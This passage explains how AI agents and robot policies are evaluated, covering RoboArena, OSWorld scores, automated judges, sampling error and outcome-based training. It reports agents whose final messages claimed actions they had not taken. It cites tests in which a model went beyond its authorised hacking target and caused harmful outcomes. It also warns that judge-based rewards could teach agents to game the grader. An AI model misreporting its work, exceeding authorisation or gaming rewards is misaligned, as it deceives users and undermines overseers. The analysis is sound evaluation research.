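Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, use the same measure but test on real robots. An evaluator at one of seven universities arranges any scene, writes any instruction, and runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which is which. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and says which one did better. In the simplest ranking model they consider, each policy has an ability $\theta$, and

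$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

so a policy whose ability is higher by 1 wins 73% of its comparisons. Their own version also estimates task difficulty, since a task that defeats both policies reveals little about either.

To test RoboArena's pairwise ranking, evaluators ran all seven policies on all 612 tasks, which gave a full ranking from 4,284 rollouts. The pairwise ranking was closer to this full ranking than the one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. The comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, because its pairs came from the same tasks as the full ranking. Evaluators often gave two policies equal progress scores but preferred one, for example because it moved more confidently.

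### Scores in late 2026

OSWorld has several versions. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presented an update to the 2024 original, and OSWorld 2.0 followed in 2026. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*; Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results; and Vellum, which reproduces Anthropic's figures.

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
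| OSWorld-Verified, August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks that need no internet access, partial credit | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic's version, partial credit | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic's version, whole task required | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% |
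| | Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% |

With partial credit, an agent that fills in most of a form correctly earns most of the marks. Fable 5.1 scores almost twice as high this way as it does when the whole task has to be right, but a user who needs the form submitted will care more about the lower score.

The table doesn't show that Fable 5.1 beats Astra, because Anthropic modified the tasks and grading, while OpenAI used the official settings on a subset. Opus 5 scored about 5 points higher in Anthropic's version, roughly the gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on November 9.

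Robot policies have no comparable leader. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* compared the standings in June 2026. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy led RoboLab, a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA, with π0.5 second. On RoboArena, the world action model DreamZero was near the top, and a VLA from the start-up Spirit was competing for first place, though based on few comparisons. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's. The two rankings can correlate strongly and still have different leaders, because a correlation over some 20 policies depends mostly on separating good policies from bad ones.

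Some teams that volunteered to test policies for RoboArena often left assigned comparisons unfinished, which could bias the ranking if they dropped the ones they disliked. Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, reported evidence of manipulation and said the maintainers had taken steps to protect the benchmark. The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons.

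### When the judge is wrong

In early 2025, developers reported success rates close to 90% for web agents on an older live benchmark, WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web and had people judge the results. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%, and the highest-scoring of these was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

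Part of the gap came from WebVoyager's easier tasks. An agent that could only search Google and open one of the results solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web. The six agents also had instructions not to use Google, so the two sets of results don't measure the same thing. WebVoyager's automatic judge also contributed to the gap. It agreed with people on only 74% to 79% of attempts, largely because it relied on agents' final messages, which sometimes described things the agents hadn't done.

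WebJudge does better, but its errors are easy to miss. The table shows its verdicts on Operator's 300 attempts, using two different language models. The last two rows can be calculated from the others, because the two kinds of disagreement add up to the total and the difference between them equals the gap in success rates.

| | GPT-4o as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (people: 61.3%) | 71.8% | 58.3% |
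| Agreement with people | 81.8% | 83.7% |
| Failures judged successful | About 43 | About 20 |
| Successes judged failed | About 12 | About 29 |

With GPT-4o, the judge marked more than a third of Operator's 116 failed attempts as successes. With o4-mini, its estimate of the success rate is only 3 points off, but only because false passes and false failures nearly cancel out. About one verdict in six is wrong, which matters to a developer who wants to know which attempts failed.

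Scripts also misgrade tasks, usually by marking successful attempts as failures. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, people judged that an agent based on Claude 3.7 had succeeded on 55.1% of tasks, while the official rules counted 30.8% as successes.

### Software, step limits and luck

A published score measures a model together with the software around it, which determines what the model receives and how it can act. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran Claude Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web in two such setups, Browser-Use and SeeAct. The model scored 40.0% with Browser-Use, at a cost of $1,577, and 36.7% with SeeAct, at a cost of $246. The difference in success is ten tasks and could be chance, but Browser-Use cost more than six times as much.

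Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists the tool setting with each score and groups scores by step limit. With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 20.3%, but GPT-5.5 had a "Batch Tool" while Opus had the standard setting. Step limits favour agents that settle on an approach early. When Operator succeeded, it took on average 2.6 times as many steps as a person, partly because it explored and rechecked its work. At that rate, a task that takes a person eight steps would take Operator about 21, just over the 20 that Chen and colleagues allow.

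Small samples cause more trouble for robots, where each attempt takes someone's time. If a policy succeeds in 7 of 10 rollouts, its true success rate might be quite different from 70%. For a true rate $p$, the chance of at least 7 successes is

$$P(X \ge 7) = \sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

This falls to 2.5% when $p$ is about 0.35, so rates below that are hard to reconcile with the result. Similarly, the chance of 7 or fewer successes falls to 2.5% when $p$ is about 0.93. The 95% interval is therefore 35% to 93%. More rollouts narrow it slowly:

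| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 79% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 67% to 73% |

If one policy succeeds in 7 of 10 rollouts and a second in 4 of 10, the difference is only weak evidence that the first is better. If both policies really succeeded 55% of the time, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still appear about 26% of the time. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A hundred rollouts on the same table under the same lighting give a precise success rate for that setup, but little information about performance in other kitchens.

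Even a reported standard deviation can be misleading. Yutori's list gives Fable 5's OSWorld-Verified score a standard deviation of 0.0, but the score comes from a single run, which can't show how much results vary between runs.

### What a finished task can hide

A script that looks only for the new alarm will pass an agent that also deleted another alarm. Chen and colleagues' rule against extra items catches this kind of damage in a shopping cart, but a check of the final cart can't detect a message the agent sent to the wrong person.

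OpenAI tests for harm separately, using computer tasks chosen because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol caused bad outcomes in 22.0% of them, Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5% and GPT-6 Astra in 2.4%. Adding a second system that reviews actions reduced Sol's rate to 4.3%. Rates should be much lower on ordinary tasks, and these are one company's tests of its own and its competitor's models. Sol caused bad outcomes about nine times as often as Astra but scored only 7 points lower on OSWorld 2.0, so the difference in harm could not have been inferred from those scores.

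OpenAI also tested how models respond to hacking tasks that are difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. An evaluator who counted only completed tasks would score an honest refusal the same as a failed unauthorised attack.

A success rate also doesn't show why an agent failed. When Xue and colleagues classified Operator's failures by hand, 57.7% involved filters or sorting, such as a wrong price range, and 19.6% involved navigation. Other agents tended to repeat actions or give up early. A developer would fix these problems in different ways.

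### Training on the outcome

If developers can check whether an attempt succeeded, they can also train on the answer. In GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Yang and colleagues use, the model produces a group of outputs and each one gets a score relative to the others:

$$\hat A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Yang and colleagues apply this to single actions, but it also works for whole attempts. If an agent tries a task eight times and succeeds twice, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58, and training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every reward is the same and the agent learns nothing from them.

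Training therefore starts with imitation. A policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, so it would almost never learn. If behaviour cloning first raises its success rate to 15%, that chance rises to 73%. Demonstrations of the task aren't strictly necessary if a model already succeeds sometimes, as Tang and colleagues' reasoning model did on LIBERO.

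After that, success can rise while agreement with the demonstrators falls. Suppose people looking for an old email browse their folders nine times in ten, which works 70% of the time, and otherwise use the search box, which works 90% of the time. A policy that imitates this mix succeeds in 72% of attempts and makes the same first move as the demonstrator 82% of the time. Searching succeeds more often than average, so outcome training makes the policy search more often. A policy that always searches succeeds 90% of the time but matches the demonstrator's first move only 10% of the time.

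Training GUI agents on outcomes requires many working phones or browsers and a way to check each result. Yang and colleagues list several groups that train this way, but they reward their own agents for matching recorded actions. During this stage, their 3-billion-parameter agent gained about 11 points in agreement on Mind2Web and 12 in success on AndroidWorld, as one would hope when agreement is the reward. Over the whole training recipe, including fine-tuning, their 8-billion-parameter agent gained 12.2 points on AndroidWorld and 8.7 on Online-Mind2Web.

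A model judge could assign rewards in place of the script, and Xue and colleagues suggest WebJudge for this. When its best version judged attempts from five other benchmarks, 82% of the attempts it passed had succeeded. The other 18% had failed but would still be rewarded, so an agent in training could learn to produce more of the failures that the judge passes.

For robots, Generalist AI included learning from experience in GEN-1, the April 2026 successor to GEN-0. The company fine-tuned each version on the same tasks:

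| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also had more pretraining data, human guidance and new methods for running the model. The company doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so the gain can't all be credited to reinforcement learning. GEN-1 used about an hour of robot data per task.

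GEN-1 can also work faster than the people who demonstrated the tasks, which Generalist AI attributes partly to learning from experience. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0. An offline test would count this speed as error. If a demonstrator moves the arm steadily from one point to another in a second, and a policy makes the same movement in half the time and then waits, its predicted positions over that second differ from the demonstrator's by a quarter of the distance on average.
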